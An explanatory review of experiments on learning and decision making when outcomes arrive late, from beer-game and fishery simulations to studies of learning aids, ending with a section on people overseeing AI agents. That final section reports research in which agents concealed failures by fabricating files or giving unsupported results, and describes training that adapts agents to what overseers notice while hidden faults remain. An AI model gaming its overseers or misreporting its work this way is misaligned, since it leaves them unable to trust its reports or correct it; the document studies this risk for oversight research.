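Diaz Pauli and Heino used bowls of fish-shaped sweets to test whether training in fisheries science affects how people harvest a shared resource. They put the bowls on coffee tables at a university, a marine research institute and the Norwegian fisheries directorate, and added new sweets each day according to how many were left. Each bowl began with 50 sweets and could supply about 13 a day indefinitely. By the end of the eight-day experiment, 55% of the bowls were empty. Harvest rates did not differ significantly between the five groups with fisheries training and the six without it.

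With only 11 groups, however, the test could have missed a substantial benefit. In four groups, someone spontaneously took charge of the bowl, and these groups took significantly fewer sweets. Three of the four had fisheries training. Training may therefore help by making it more likely that someone will take charge, but four groups are too few to establish this. The bowls were also shared, unlike Moxnes's fishery, and some people may not have taken the exercise seriously.

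### Experienced managers and late software

In 2008, Kishore Sengupta, Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Luk Van Wassenhove reported on several hundred experienced project managers who had run a simulated software project. Most finished late and over budget, with many defects. Eight to Late's *Do project managers learn from experience?* (2008), a practitioner's review of the study, adds that most of the managers recognised the problems from their own projects.

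In a separate simulation, the researchers had managers decide at intervals how many people to hire for a project whose requirements grew while it was under way. New staff took time to arrive and more time to become useful. The longer either delay was, the worse the managers' hiring decisions became.

People who have accepted a job but can't yet do it are part of a manager's supply line. Suppose a project needs ten more people, and each takes four months to arrive and learn the work. A manager who hires ten people every month until progress improves will have hired 40 before the first ten make any difference.

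Two further simulations showed errors that have less to do with delay. Managers gave overly cautious estimates even when their projects were going well, and none revised their goals when the scope changed, although they were free to. Those who stuck to a low initial budget neglected quality assurance, which led to more defects and higher costs.

The researchers suspect that managers give cautious estimates to get more time or staff. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Experience Trap* reports that managers often know their targets are unreliable, but business culture discourages them from renegotiating. They may therefore have been following habits that make sense at work. The hiring simulation is better evidence that the managers misjudged delays.

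Many managers received feedback, ran the simulation again and made the same mistakes. Van Wassenhove thinks their experience had ingrained these habits so deeply that they needed help to unlearn them. This would fit Rahmandad and Gary's finding that managers were more confident in their prior beliefs than other participants. But poor results from experienced managers don't show that their experience was worthless, since beginners might have done worse.

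Eight to Late objects that simulations leave out personal relationships and organisational culture, and that they hide information a good project manager would get by talking to people. This objection is reasonable when managers fail because they lack information, but it is less convincing for hiring, because a manager can know how many people she has already hired without asking anyone.

### Do real companies' orders swing too much?

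If beer-game errors are common in business, companies' orders should vary more than their sales. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) tested this by comparing the goods flowing into American industries with their sales. Inflows varied more than sales in wholesale industries, but not in most retail or manufacturing industries.

Seasonal demand explains part of this. A toy maker can prepare for Christmas by producing steadily for months, so its production varies less than its sales. Of the 75 industries that Cachon and colleagues studied, 39 amplified changes in demand, but 61 did when the researchers removed seasonal changes from the data.

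Industry totals can also hide swings in individual companies' orders. Suppose two shops each sell 100 cases a month. One orders 150 cases in the first month and 50 in the second, while the other does the reverse. Both shops' orders swing widely, but together they order 200 cases each month.

In *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, Bray and Mendelson (2012) analyzed quarterly data on 4,689 public American firms from 1974 to 2008. About 65% of the firms amplified the variability in demand. The average amplification was 15.8% of that variability, and the median was 6.7%. Amplification differed greatly from firm to firm, and the average was a third lower after 1994 than in the years up to then.

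These swings are much milder than those in the laboratory. The retailers in Croson and Donohue's beer game, who knew how demand varied, placed orders whose variance was about 60% higher than that of demand. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the players ordered every week, while the companies' data are quarterly and don't show swings that begin and end within a quarter. *In search of intra-industry bullwhips* (Jin, DeHoratius and Schmidt, 2017) also points out that some studies of companies use substitutes for actual order data.

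Even accurate data on swings would not prove misperception, because sound decisions can also produce them. The careful manager in the earlier beer example counted every case on its way and still ordered 24 cases in a week when she sold eight. Bray and Mendelson show mathematically that the best policy can amplify swings in demand when having the wrong amount of stock is expensive compared with changing production.

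Swings can also come from customers who exaggerate their needs when a supplier is rationing. *The bullwhip effect in supply chains* recommends that suppliers allocate scarce goods based on past sales rather than orders, which removes the reason to exaggerate.

Bray and Mendelson also estimated how far ahead firms learned of the demand changes they amplified. Excluding seasonal changes, about half of the amplification came from changes firms learned of less than three months ahead, and 30% came from changes they knew about more than nine months ahead, so surprise can't explain all of it. But early knowledge doesn't rule out misperception, since beer game players who knew demand would never change still ordered too much.

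Researchers looking for misperception in a company would need to know its stock and outstanding orders at the time of each decision. They could then estimate how much weight managers gave to outstanding orders, as Sterman did with his players.

The evidence from real fisheries is similarly ambiguous. Moxnes notes that many fleets' catching capacity grew too large even after governments took control of their coastal waters in the 1970s, and that public subsidies added to the excess. He considers this a strong indication of misperception. But governments may have subsidised fleets to protect jobs and votes, knowing that fish stocks would suffer.

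### Watching experts or testing them

In 1993, Brehmer and the psychologist Dietrich Dörner argued for microworlds as a middle way between laboratory tasks that are too simple to resemble real decisions and field studies in which too much happens at once to establish causes.

Güss, Tuason and Orduña, in *Strategies, tactics, and errors in dynamic decision making in an Asian sample*, argue against relying on field studies. Investigators who start with an accident already know how it ended, so the decisions that led to it may look more foolish than they were. Sound decisions can turn out badly, and accidents often have several causes. In a microworld, researchers can record decisions as people make them. Güss and colleagues did this with 103 students in the Philippines, who twice fought a series of 15 simulated forest fires. The students' strategies and errors predicted how well they did.

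Researchers in the naturalistic tradition, which studies people making decisions in their own jobs, are more concerned with who takes part. Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, complain that most research on decisions had used inexperienced people and artificial tasks. They studied 17 senior firefighters, with a median of 24 years' experience, during a group of American forest fires that burned for a month. About 4,000 people fought the fires. Two observers lived with the firefighters for eight days, and one did further interviews three and five months later. The researchers analysed 110 decisions.

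In 51% of these decisions, the commanders recognised what was happening and what to do without comparing alternatives. They compared possible actions in 45%. An earlier study of city fire commanders by Klein's group found that less experienced commanders deliberated more over their options.

One commander was supervising a crew of about 80 between steep ridges when the smoke began to lift and the fire grew more active. He then heard that the command radio would be out of service for a while. He checked the wind, asked for a helicopter to look for fire below them and told his crew how they would escape to a creek. When observers reported smoke below, he was able to send everyone down at once because he had already worked out what to do. Brehmer's students also prepared for fires by moving their units early, but the commander prepared for a particular danger he had learned to recognise.

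Another commander saw a full day in advance that a fire would outgrow the team fighting it. He watched until the fire and the weather matched his prediction, and then ordered a more qualified team. He understood how the fire would develop, but ordering the team a day earlier might have worked better. It might also have taken the team away from a more urgent fire. Taynor and colleagues recorded how commanders made decisions and did not compare the results with a benchmark. In a microworld, researchers could run the same fire with each choice and compare the outcomes.

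The interviews are also limited evidence of how people think. The firefighters themselves chose 62% of the decisions, as the most critical they had made. The researchers asked about only five decisions as they were made, and people may later forget alternatives they briefly considered. Even so, the observers saw experts use skills that a student in front of a map has had no chance to develop.

The two sides disagree partly because Klein's group studied how experts decide, while Brehmer and Dörner studied which features of a task cause people to fail. To find out whether expertise overcomes those features, researchers need to compare experts and beginners on a task that has a benchmark and, preferably, resembles the experts' own work.

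### What the job adds and takes away

Professionals have support at work that participants in most microworlds lack. Players in the beer game had reason to distrust teammates whose plans they didn't know, but the forest firefighters belonged to teams that stayed together from year to year. Understanding what their colleagues were trying to achieve was important in 85% of their decisions. They held two planning meetings and two briefings a day, and if more than about five to seven managers reported to one person, they divided that person's section. They also had to qualify for their posts through training and experience. These arrangements help with incomplete information and poor coordination, but they don't necessarily teach anyone to allow for delay.

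Recent spoken information from someone else was a driving factor in 88% of the firefighters' decisions. The NEWFIRE microworld gives students an accurate map at once, so it leaves out a real source of delay and is easier in that respect.

Managers outside the laboratory may also get expert advice. In *Are advice adhered to?*, Moxnes acknowledges that the experiments could be criticised for leaving it out. But advisers can disagree, and a popular recommendation may rest on the same misperceptions as the manager's own judgement. Brekke and Moxnes add that real managers have to consider interest groups and goals that an experimenter leaves out. A fisheries minister may therefore ignore a good recommendation because of these other considerations, even if he or she understands how the fish stock behaves.

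However, workplaces lack much of what lets people learn in a microworld. Fu and Gonzalez's participants played nearly the same beer game 20 times and saw the cost of each attempt, while a manager rarely gets to repeat a project with one decision changed. According to Van Wassenhove, someone running 20 projects at different stages can easily lose track of what each action achieved. Companies give managers plenty of reports, but these often don't connect actions with outcomes.

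Sengupta (2015), in *Why relying on experience could actually harm your business*, argues that managers may know that results are delayed and still reason as if they were immediate. They then turn the wrong lessons into standard practices, which they take with them when they change jobs.

### From a good score to a good manager

A microworld could help companies choose managers if high scores predicted good work. Researchers could test this by having inventory managers play the beer game and comparing their scores with the later costs of their inventories. The comparison would have to allow for luck and differences between jobs, and run long enough for the effects of the managers' decisions to appear.

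Selection could hide a real connection between managers' game scores and their results. If a company promotes only people who handle delays well, its managers will have similar scores, and the remaining differences in their results will come mostly from other things. The game could therefore measure something useful even if the correlation among those managers is weak.

Sengupta and his co-authors cite a case in which managers' real projects improved significantly after simulation games were introduced. This suggests that people can apply at work what they learn in a simulation. But it doesn't show that the best players make the best managers, and a single case can't easily rule out other reasons for the improvement.

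### Where experience is likely to help

Professional experience alone does not reliably keep people from mishandling delays in an unfamiliar simulation. The evidence is fairly strong, because it comes from several professions and from tasks as different as fishing, software and beer distribution. It is less certain whether professionals do somewhat better than students, and how much harm these errors do at work. Laboratory losses are a poor guide to the size of real ones, since companies have procedures and colleagues that may catch a mistake, but also pressures that may make it worse.

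The success of expert firefighters is consistent with this. Someone who places crews on a fire line can often see within hours how the fire responds, and does this many times in a career. The owner of a new fishing fleet may not discover for years that it is too large, and by then has already paid for the boats. Over twenty years, the firefighter could get thousands of useful lessons and the fleet owner only two or three.

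## What improves learning when outcomes come late

A fleet owner who gets two or three useful lessons in a career can't rely on experience alone. Researchers have tried to help people in this position by changing the task, the information they see on screen, how they practise and how much of the decision they make themselves.

An aid can raise someone's score without teaching them anything. A driver who follows satellite navigation reaches the address but may not find it again without the device. Aided performance is how well people do with help, and learning is the improvement that remains when the help ends. Experimenters therefore have to remove the aid to measure learning, and also give people a different task to test whether the learning transfers. Several of the experiments below do neither.

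### Shorter delays and shared sales figures

The most direct remedy is to shorten the delay. With four-week deliveries, the forgetful manager in the earlier beer example ended up with 52 cases when she wanted 12. If deliveries took two weeks and she still ignored the orders on their way, her stock would swing between 4 and 20 cases. If they took one week, her stock would dip to 8 cases, return to 12 a week later and stay there, because she would have no outstanding orders to forget when she placed a new one.

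In *Supply Chain Decision Making*, Steckel, Gupta and Banerji (2004) found that people managing a simulated supply chain based on the beer game did better when order and delivery cycles were shorter. Showing players what customers were buying helped with some patterns of demand but not others. When sales followed an S-shaped curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, the changing sales figures could distract players further up the chain from the orders they had just received and the beer already on its way.

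An earlier survey of beer-game experiments, *Experimental Economics and Supply-Chain Management*, suggested shortening delays and sharing both sales and stock figures. The case for shorter delays is stronger than the case for sharing sales figures. A factory manager who sees sales figures knows what customers want, but still has to fill the distributor's orders, which may be much larger.

The manager with one-week deliveries has learned nothing, and would make the same mistake again if deliveries slowed down. However, some evidence suggests that shorter delays also help people understand a task. Hsiao and Richardson review two experiments from the 1980s, by Berry, Broadbent and colleagues, in which people answered questions about a task better when their decisions had more direct effects. At least one of these tasks was a simple game without feedback loops, so the result may not hold for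 a supply chain. In many systems, nobody can shorten the delay. A depleted fish stock, for example, takes years to recover, however quickly the owner gets the figures.

### Graphs, tables and redesigned screens

If the delay can't be removed, a clearer display may help people cope with it. The investment game showed players nearly everything about the simulated economy, but critics doubted that players could use it all. Bois, in *Decision Support Within Complex Systems*, describes two attempts to improve the screen. In 1990, George Richardson and John Rohrbaugh added the current shortfall in capacity and the amount of capital about to wear out. Half of their players improved and half did worse. In 2000, Edward Howie and colleagues put all the information on a single screen and concluded that better presentation improved scores, although their results were also mixed. They also tested what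 players knew about the game and found large gaps before play and, despite the complete display, afterward.

Graphs and tables seem to help in different ways. *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (Atkins, Wood and Rutgers, 2002) found that, in an inventory task, people given feedback as graphs performed better, while people given tables showed stronger evidence of learning. Neither group responded faster.

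One possible reason is that people reading a table have to calculate changes that a graph makes visible. If stock falls from 40 to 34, then to 30 and 28, a graph shows that the fall is slowing. Someone reading a table has to subtract to find falls of 6, 4 and 2, and may learn more about how the stock behaves by doing so. The experiment did not establish this explanation. If it is correct, a manager who only needs good results this year should have the graph, and a trainee might do better to start with the table.

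The reasons participants recorded for their decisions showed that they knew what made the task complex, but they couldn't deal with it effectively in either format. This suggests that overlooking the difficulty isn't the only reason people do badly in such tasks.

### Explaining causes as well as reporting results

Researchers distinguish outcome feedback from cognitive feedback, which is information about how a task works or how to approach it, and from feedforward, which is advice or training before the task begins. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid (1993) compared all three among people managing simulated software projects. Such tests were rare. According to *Exploration of Outcome Feedback*, researchers had mostly taken the value of outcome feedback for granted because every dynamic task supplies it.

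According to Bois, people in the outcome group saw numerical reports on the project. The cognitive feedback group could also consult graphs of the relevant variables over time and a table summarising them. The feedforward group had an hour of training before starting. The cognitive feedback group did best, followed by the feedforward group, and the outcome group did poorly. Goodwin's 1991 thesis, *Feedback in dynamic decision making*, made the same comparison and also found cognitive feedback best, but Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid supervised it, so it does not count as independent confirmation.

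As Bois describes it, the cognitive feedback was largely a better display, so the result doesn't show whether people benefited from understanding causes or from seeing trends at a glance, as people with graphs did in the inventory task.

Training beforehand does not always help. Hsiao and Richardson describe a 1995 experiment by Maxwell in which students spent two days learning about simulation techniques and social welfare, then did no better than untrained students. General background may be less useful than advice about the particular decisions people are about to make, though the two experiments differed in too many ways to settle this.

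### An early lead that disappeared

*Building Cognitive Feedback into a Microworld Learning Environment* (Langley, 1995) tested what happens when the explanations stop, which neither of these comparisons shows. The participants were 64 postgraduate management students in London. Each student played a group of independent oil producers for 25 simulated years and decided every year how much new capacity to approve. They played six games over two weeks, with as much time as they liked. The structure of the oil market stayed the same, but demand and the other producers' strategies changed from game to game.

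All the students saw their results, and one group saw nothing else. A second group also had a diagram of the market's feedback loops, and could click on a variable to read what would raise or lower it. A third group had advice on the decision, including how much new capacity to order at different oil prices. A fourth had both the diagram and the advice. After the third game, no group had either.

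The students with aids earned more than the others in the first three games. Then their results stopped improving or got worse, while the group without aids kept improving, and by the sixth game all four groups had similar results. Students given advice on the decision did best at first and then declined. Those with the diagram maintained their average, but the share of them who beat the benchmark fell from 56% in the third and fourth games to 35% in the sixth, a drop of only about three people in a group of about 16.

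Langley concludes that the aids sped up surface learning but did not produce the deeper kind that lasts. Students may have used the aids too little for that, since they spent an average of 7.2 minutes looking at the help screens in the first game and 1.4 minutes in the third. The statistical analysis appears to treat all 384 games as separate observations, although each student played six of them, so the early lead is less certain than the paper's figures suggest.

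In the last game, students who had used both aids earned about as much as the group without aids but finished faster, in an average of 11.7 minutes compared with 20.1. Langley counts this as a lasting gain in productivity. But the aided group had already been much faster in the first game, at 43.5 minutes compared with 95.4, so it may have contained faster players.

Even a temporary lead is useful when early mistakes have serious consequences. A fleet owner can't afford to make three poor investments before catching up with the others, even if a student can play three poor games without much harm.

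An aid can also do harm when people have to act quickly. In a real-time task, watching the system and choosing what to do draw on the same limited attention. *Cognitive Support for Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making* (Lerch and Harter, 2001) reports two studies of support meant either to free attention for watching or to help with the choice through feedback or a look ahead. Some kinds of support made performance worse. The oil market in Langley's task did not change while students read a help screen, but someone fighting a moving fire has to look away from it to read advice.

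### Slower practice

If attention is scarce, people might learn more by practising slowly before they have to perform at full speed. Lerch, Gonzalez and Lebiere (1999) tested this in *Learning Under High Cognitive Workload*, using the simulated water plant, where players pump out tanks before their deadlines. The 33 participants practised for 48 minutes a day on two days. Over the two days, one group played a fast, eight-minute version 12 times, and the other played a slow, 24-minute version four times. On the third day, everyone played the fast version six times.

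The two groups did about equally well on the first day, but the slow group then improved more, even though it had played a third as many games and waited three times as many minutes to see the results of each decision. Time to think evidently mattered more here than getting results quickly or often.

The benefit went mostly to people with low scores on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns. Low scorers who practised at full speed learned little over the three days, while high scorers did well either way. Lerch and colleagues suggest that running the plant at full speed leaves some people no mental capacity for noticing what worked.

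The slow group kept this gain on the last day, when they had to play at full speed. It is less clear what they had learned. As players improved, they relied less on standard scheduling rules, such as always emptying the tank with the least time to spare. The researchers think players were recalling what had worked in similar situations. But water arrived on the same schedule in every game, so they may have been remembering that schedule. Changing the schedule on the final day would have shown whether they could use their skill elsewhere.

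### Looking back over a run

People can also pause between attempts and discuss what happened. In *Improving Decision Making and Learning in Dynamic Tasks*, Qudrat-Ullah (2016) tested two forms of this debriefing with nearly 100 executive MBA participants who managed a simulated fishing fleet. After a practice run and a scored run, one group took a short break without discussion. Another compared their decisions with an expert's solution. The last group discussed the feedback loops and delays that had produced their results. Everyone then managed the fleet again.

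Both debriefed groups did better than the group that took a break. The group that discussed the causes did best and also knew most about how the fishery worked. The debriefed groups may have done better partly because they spent more time on the task with an instructor, but this can't easily explain why one kind of debriefing worked better than the other. No group did better than the benchmark rule.

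Qudrat-Ullah expects debriefing to help people apply what they learn to other tasks, but the second scored run used the same fishery. An expert's solution might be useless if the stock grew half as fast, but understanding the delays should still help. If so, the gap between the two debriefed groups would be wider in a new fishery than in the original.

### Choosing a policy for forty years

A manager who decides every year is tempted to change course before the last decision has shown its effects. Requiring the manager to choose one policy and keep to it would prevent this. This should improve learning because the ideal learner in the Harvard Game learned faster when it repeated its choices. Deciding only once also saves time, so people can test more policies in the same session.

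McCormack and Ford, in *Impacts of Dynamic Decision Making and Policy Development Modes*, compared the two approaches with 38 students in Norway and the United States. The students had 20 minutes to learn to keep a deer population at 30,000 for 40 simulated years by sowing grass, hunting deer, and hunting or importing predators. Half made new decisions every year, while the others set a policy at the start and watched all 40 years unfold. Before and after the task, everyone answered 25 questions about what affected what and whether the effect was immediate or delayed.

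Students who set a policy did not improve their overall understanding significantly more than students who decided every year. They gained more on questions about simple links and on questions about immediate effects, but these two sets of questions may largely overlap. They had no significant advantage on the 16 questions about delayed effects, where setting a policy should have helped most.

Twenty minutes may have been too short. Hsiao and Richardson cite a 1989 experiment by Sanderson in which people who practised for up to two days got better at explaining the task as their scores improved, though Sanderson also measured understanding differently. In McCormack and Ford's experiment, students who understood more did not get better results. After a second experiment, Ford and McCormack (2000) revised the hypothesis in *Effects of Time Scale Focus on System Understanding in Decision Support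 Systems*, proposing that the benefit depends on the combination of the time span people attend to and the time span over which they control the system.

### Letting a rule decide

People can also hand some of the judgement to a rule. In the beer game, Sterman's fitted rules saved 5%, or about $25 of the $507 that each player cost the team, while the benchmark rule cost only $51. The fitted rules were more consistent than the players but reproduced their tendency to forget orders already placed, which cost far more than their inconsistency.

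A rule from outside can correct the habit itself. Bois gave about half of the players in an experiment with the investment game a card with this rule, which Richardson and Rohrbaugh had devised:

$$\text{order} = 2 \times \text{wear} + \frac{\text{shortfall}}{2} - \text{capital already on order}$$

Wear is the capital that will wear out this turn, and the shortfall is the gap between demand and capacity, or zero if there is none. At the start of the game, 50 units wear out, there is no shortfall and 50 units are on order, so the player should order 100 + 0 − 50 = 50. Subtracting the units on order makes the player count the supply line in full. Bois reports that the rule scores 67, while the best possible score is 19. About half of the players had a new tutorial on how the economy comes into balance. Some players got both aids and some got neither.

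Bois recruited 150 students and excluded 12 who scored above 4,000. Among the other 138, both the card and the tutorial improved the average score over two games, but no player's average was as good as the rule's 67. Some players threw the card aside, and others gave up partway through the calculations. Only some followed it to the end, although the card stated that an expert had recommended the formula and that patience would probably bring an outstanding score.

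Both aids clearly helped the 51% of players who strongly agreed that they had done their best. Neither made a measurable difference for the rest. Bois concludes that low motivation can hide the benefit of an aid. But players rated their effort after seeing their scores, and those who had done well may have been more willing to say they had tried hard. Each player also faced the same rise in demand in both games and kept the card throughout, so the experiment shows how well people use a rule, not what they learn from it.

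### When a correct clue makes things worse

Rules like this cover every situation in the game. Outside advice often covers only some, and a computer simulation suggests that a little correct advice can be worse than none when results come late. The simulation, from *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems*, has a learner look for a goal among 64 positions. From each position, the learner can take any of six steps to a neighbouring one, and it gets a reward only when it reaches the goal.

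Since most steps bring no reward, the learner has to solve the problem of credit assignment. It does this by giving value to positions along the way. After each step it updates its estimate $Q$ of what the step was worth:

$$Q(S,A) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(S,A) + \alpha\,[R + \gamma\,Q(S',A')]$$

$S$ is the learner's position, $A$ is the step it took from there, and $R$ is the reward, which is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. $S'$ is the new position and $A'$ is the next step. The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.8, and $\gamma$ (0.9) makes later rewards count for a little less. A step that reaches the goal comes to be worth 1. A step that leads to a position next to the goal can be worth up to 0.9, the one before that up to 0.81, and so on. Value spreads backwards from the goal, so the learner no longer has to wait for the end to judge a step.

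The learner practises 99 times, choosing its steps almost at random, and then uses what it has learned. It reaches the goal in an average of 6.6 steps without clues and 3.0 with a correct clue in every position. But with a clue in just one position, it needs 199.5. Clues help only when more than 23 of the 63 positions have them.

The problem arises because the learner values finding a clue at 1, the same as reaching the goal. If the clue is three steps from the goal, following it leaves the learner two steps away. Going back to the clue is then worth 0.9, while going on towards the goal is worth at most 0.9, and usually less because the learner often wandered off from there during practice. So it goes back, then follows the clue out again. If the clue had been two steps from the goal, following it would have put the learner next to the goal, and it would have taken the last step, which is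 worth 1. This agrees with the simulations, where a clue one or two steps from the goal did little harm, but one three steps away raised the average to 289 steps.

The harm disappears if the learner values a clue at a quarter of the reward for reaching the goal, but not if the learner values it at half. Guidance about the last few steps also works much better than guidance about the first few. The paper suggests letting people explore on their own before giving them advice, so that they already know what to do after following it.

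The harm is likely to be smaller for people than for the model's learner. A person would probably notice that they had come back to the same clue 50 times, but the learner can't, because the clue's value never falls. The paper's examples from business are even weaker evidence. Merck, for instance, based a Covid-19 vaccine on the method that had worked for its Ebola vaccine, and later abandoned the vaccine. That method was a reasonable thing to try, and its failure doesn't show that Merck overvalued it. A milder version of the problem is still believable. A manager who is praised for completing each recommended step may keep completing steps that no longer bring the project closer to its goal.

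### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Effect while in place | What lasted or transferred | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter delays | Better supply-chain results | Better understanding in simple tasks | Moderate |
| Shared sales figures | Depends on demand, can distract | Unclear | Limited |
| Graphs instead of tables | Better performance | Tables showed more learning | Limited |
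| Explanations during the task | Better results in software and oil games | Lead gone by the sixth oil game | Moderate for aided results, weak for learning |
| Training beforehand | Helped in software projects, not in another simulation | Unclear | Mixed |
| Support in real time | Some kinds did harm | Unclear | Limited |
| Slow practice first | More improvement from fewer games | Lasted at full speed, on the same schedule | Limited, 33 people |
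| Debriefing about causes | Not an aid during play | Better second run in the same fishery | Limited |
| One standing policy | No overall gain in understanding | Gains on simple and immediate links only | Weak, 38 people |
| Rule fitted to a person's own decisions | Costs about 5% lower | None, since the rule decides | Moderate, from simulation |
| Rule on a card | Better scores, mainly among players who said they tried hard | Not tested without the card | Moderate for aided results |
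| Partial outside advice | Can be worse than none | Not tested with people | Computer model only |

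## What the findings predict for people overseeing AI agents

A person overseeing a long-horizon agent makes a series of linked decisions, because each change she approves alters the system that the next change must fit into. The system also changes independently of her decisions as customers use it and other people work on it. Approved changes whose effects have not yet appeared correspond to the supply line in the beer game.

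### Approving a plan for the billing system

Suppose again that an agent is rebuilding a company's billing software. It plans to keep one address for each customer and overwrite it when the customer moves. The overseer approves the plan because it is simple, and the finished code passes its tests the same afternoon. Eight months later, an auditor asks whether last year's invoices used the right local tax rates, which depended on where each customer lived at the time. If the agent had only miscalculated the tax, a developer could correct the code and reissue the invoices. But correcting the code won't recover the overwritten addresses.

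The overseer may never have noticed the choice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a single command. Agents also fill gaps in their instructions with assumptions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitors can find such choices when the agent hasn't pointed them out to the user. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers give agents instructions in advance and draft plans with them, which helps with the problems the developers anticipate.

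Someone who rates an agent's work during training has a similar difficulty. A rater comparing two designs for the billing system may prefer the simple one that passes its tests, and will probably never hear about the auditor. Training on that preference makes the agent more likely to produce similar designs.

Many organisations depend on such judgements. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. However, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, so people had frequent chances to check most of the systems.

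### Fifty changes a week

Suppose an overseer approves 50 changes a week, and 2% of them are faulty. Each fault surfaces eight weeks after she approves the change, so she hears of about one a week. Then an update to the agent raises the fault rate to 6%. By the time the first of the extra faults surfaces, she has approved another 400 changes, 24 of them faulty, compared with eight at the old rate.

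The table shows what happens if she returns to the old version of the agent at the end of week 12.

| Week | New faults that week | Faults reported that week | Hidden faults at the end of the week |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 24 |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| 16 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| 20 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 21 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

For eight weeks the reports look normal while the number of hidden faults triples. Even the reports in week 9 aren't conclusive, because weekly counts vary by chance. If faults occur independently, three or more reports would arrive in about 8% of weeks at the old rate, and one or none in about 19% of weeks at the new rate. She therefore has some reason to wait until week 12, but by then she will have approved 600 changes since the update.

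Reports continue at three a week until week 20, although the agent went back to its old fault rate in week 13. If the overseer judged her decision by the reports, she would think it had failed. She might then add a second remedy, such as banning the agent from part of the software, and credit that remedy when reports fall in week 21.

### How an overseer's task differs

Participants in the microworlds controlled the system themselves and caused many of their own problems by overreacting. An overseer who only accepts or rejects changes is less likely to cause swings like those in the beer game, unless she keeps changing the rules for the agent. But she has fewer chances to experiment, and when she rejects a change, she doesn't find out whether it would have worked.

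A developer has a great advantage over the players of the beer game, who could not replay week 5 with a smaller order. If she can reproduce a fault, she can rerun earlier versions of the software and halve the number of suspect changes each time. With 400 changes, she needs at most nine runs to find the one that introduced the fault. This largely solves the credit assignment problem for such faults, but only after they have surfaced, and it can't undo permanent harm, such as the loss of the old addresses.

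Reading the agent's log before approving its work could catch faults sooner, but people find this hard. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. One participant believed a log that listed three items in a shopping cart, although the cart contained two. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A redesigned display of the agent's requirements and assumptions helped people find errors faster, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and they were more confident when they missed an error. With only 12 people, the final study may have been too small to detect a moderate gain in accuracy.

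Companies can also compare many cases by combining reports from different teams, which makes a rise in faults clearer but doesn't reveal it any sooner. If 20 teams each approve 50 changes a week, the fault reports in the example jump from 20 to 60 in week 9, which is hard to mistake for chance. But by then the company has approved 480 faulty changes since the update, instead of the 160 it would have approved at the earlier rate.

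Other differences make the overseer's job harder. The experiments had benchmarks, but reviewers may disagree about which actions they should have stopped. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who rated the risk of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The paper also models a reviewer with limited attention, who can miss a dangerous action after reviewing too many routine ones.

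The most important difference is that training can adapt an agent to what its overseers notice, whereas a forest fire doesn't adapt to what the fire chief can see. Suppose an agent makes 20 faults in every 1,000 changes, ten visible at once and ten that surface months later. Overseers reject the visible ones, and training on their verdicts removes eight of those ten. Overseers would think faults had fallen by 80%, but the total has fallen by only 40%, from 20 to 12.

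Training agents for approval could make the problem worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that such training can reinforce whatever weakens people's judgement, so that their verdicts become a poorer guide for the next round. It cites research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or giving unsupported results. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and doesn't measure how often it occurs. If it does occur, the older experiments understate the problem, because nothing in them learned to look good to the participants.

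### What overseers are likely to get wrong

The best test would have people oversee the same agent while researchers varied how long the results took to arrive. No such experiment seems to exist, so the predictions rest on experiments in which people controlled a system themselves, and on a few oversight studies that did not vary the delay.

Overseers will probably give too little weight to approved changes whose effects haven't appeared yet. In the example, this would mean treating normal reports in week 8 as proof that the last 400 changes were sound. Beer players neglected their supply lines even when they knew how much beer was coming. An overseer knows how many changes she has approved but not how many are faulty, so her supply line is harder to estimate. However, players in Fu and Gonzalez's experiments learned to consider the supply line over 20 games.

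Overseers will probably also reward quick, visible gains. If one agent delivers ten features a week and another delivers seven and spends the rest of its time on tests that will prevent faults next quarter, an overseer who rates them on this week's work will prefer the first. Long delays similarly moved the managers in Rahmandad and Gary's study towards strategies with quick returns. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence from interviews with 12 regular users of AI. One described trying a few functions of a finished program and moving on without reading the code. But users also said they checked important work more carefully, so accepting visible results was sometimes a sensible way to save time.

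Overseers may miss harm that builds up while the weekly trend looks good, though this prediction is less certain. For example, unread code keeps piling up even when an agent writes less each week, as long as it still writes more than people read. Many people failed the department-store task, but far fewer did if they were asked directly when the total rose and fell. A screen that showed the total unread code might prevent the mistake altogether.

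When several agents and people act, overseers are likely to credit or blame the wrong action. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) reports the closest experiment. Each of the 26 participants played six naval battles lasting up to seven minutes. Every minute, the player divided a small number of aircraft between defence and attack, with one AI system advising on defence and another on attack. The final score depended mostly on when players launched their defending aircraft, and launching them late and gradually worked best. But after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even though the timing of attacks affected the score less.

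In Parakh and Feigh's study, players changed the wrong thing after a failure. The researchers attribute this to delayed feedback, but they did not vary the delay, and a running score was visible throughout, so the study can't show how much of the effect was due to delay. Players also made the final decisions themselves.

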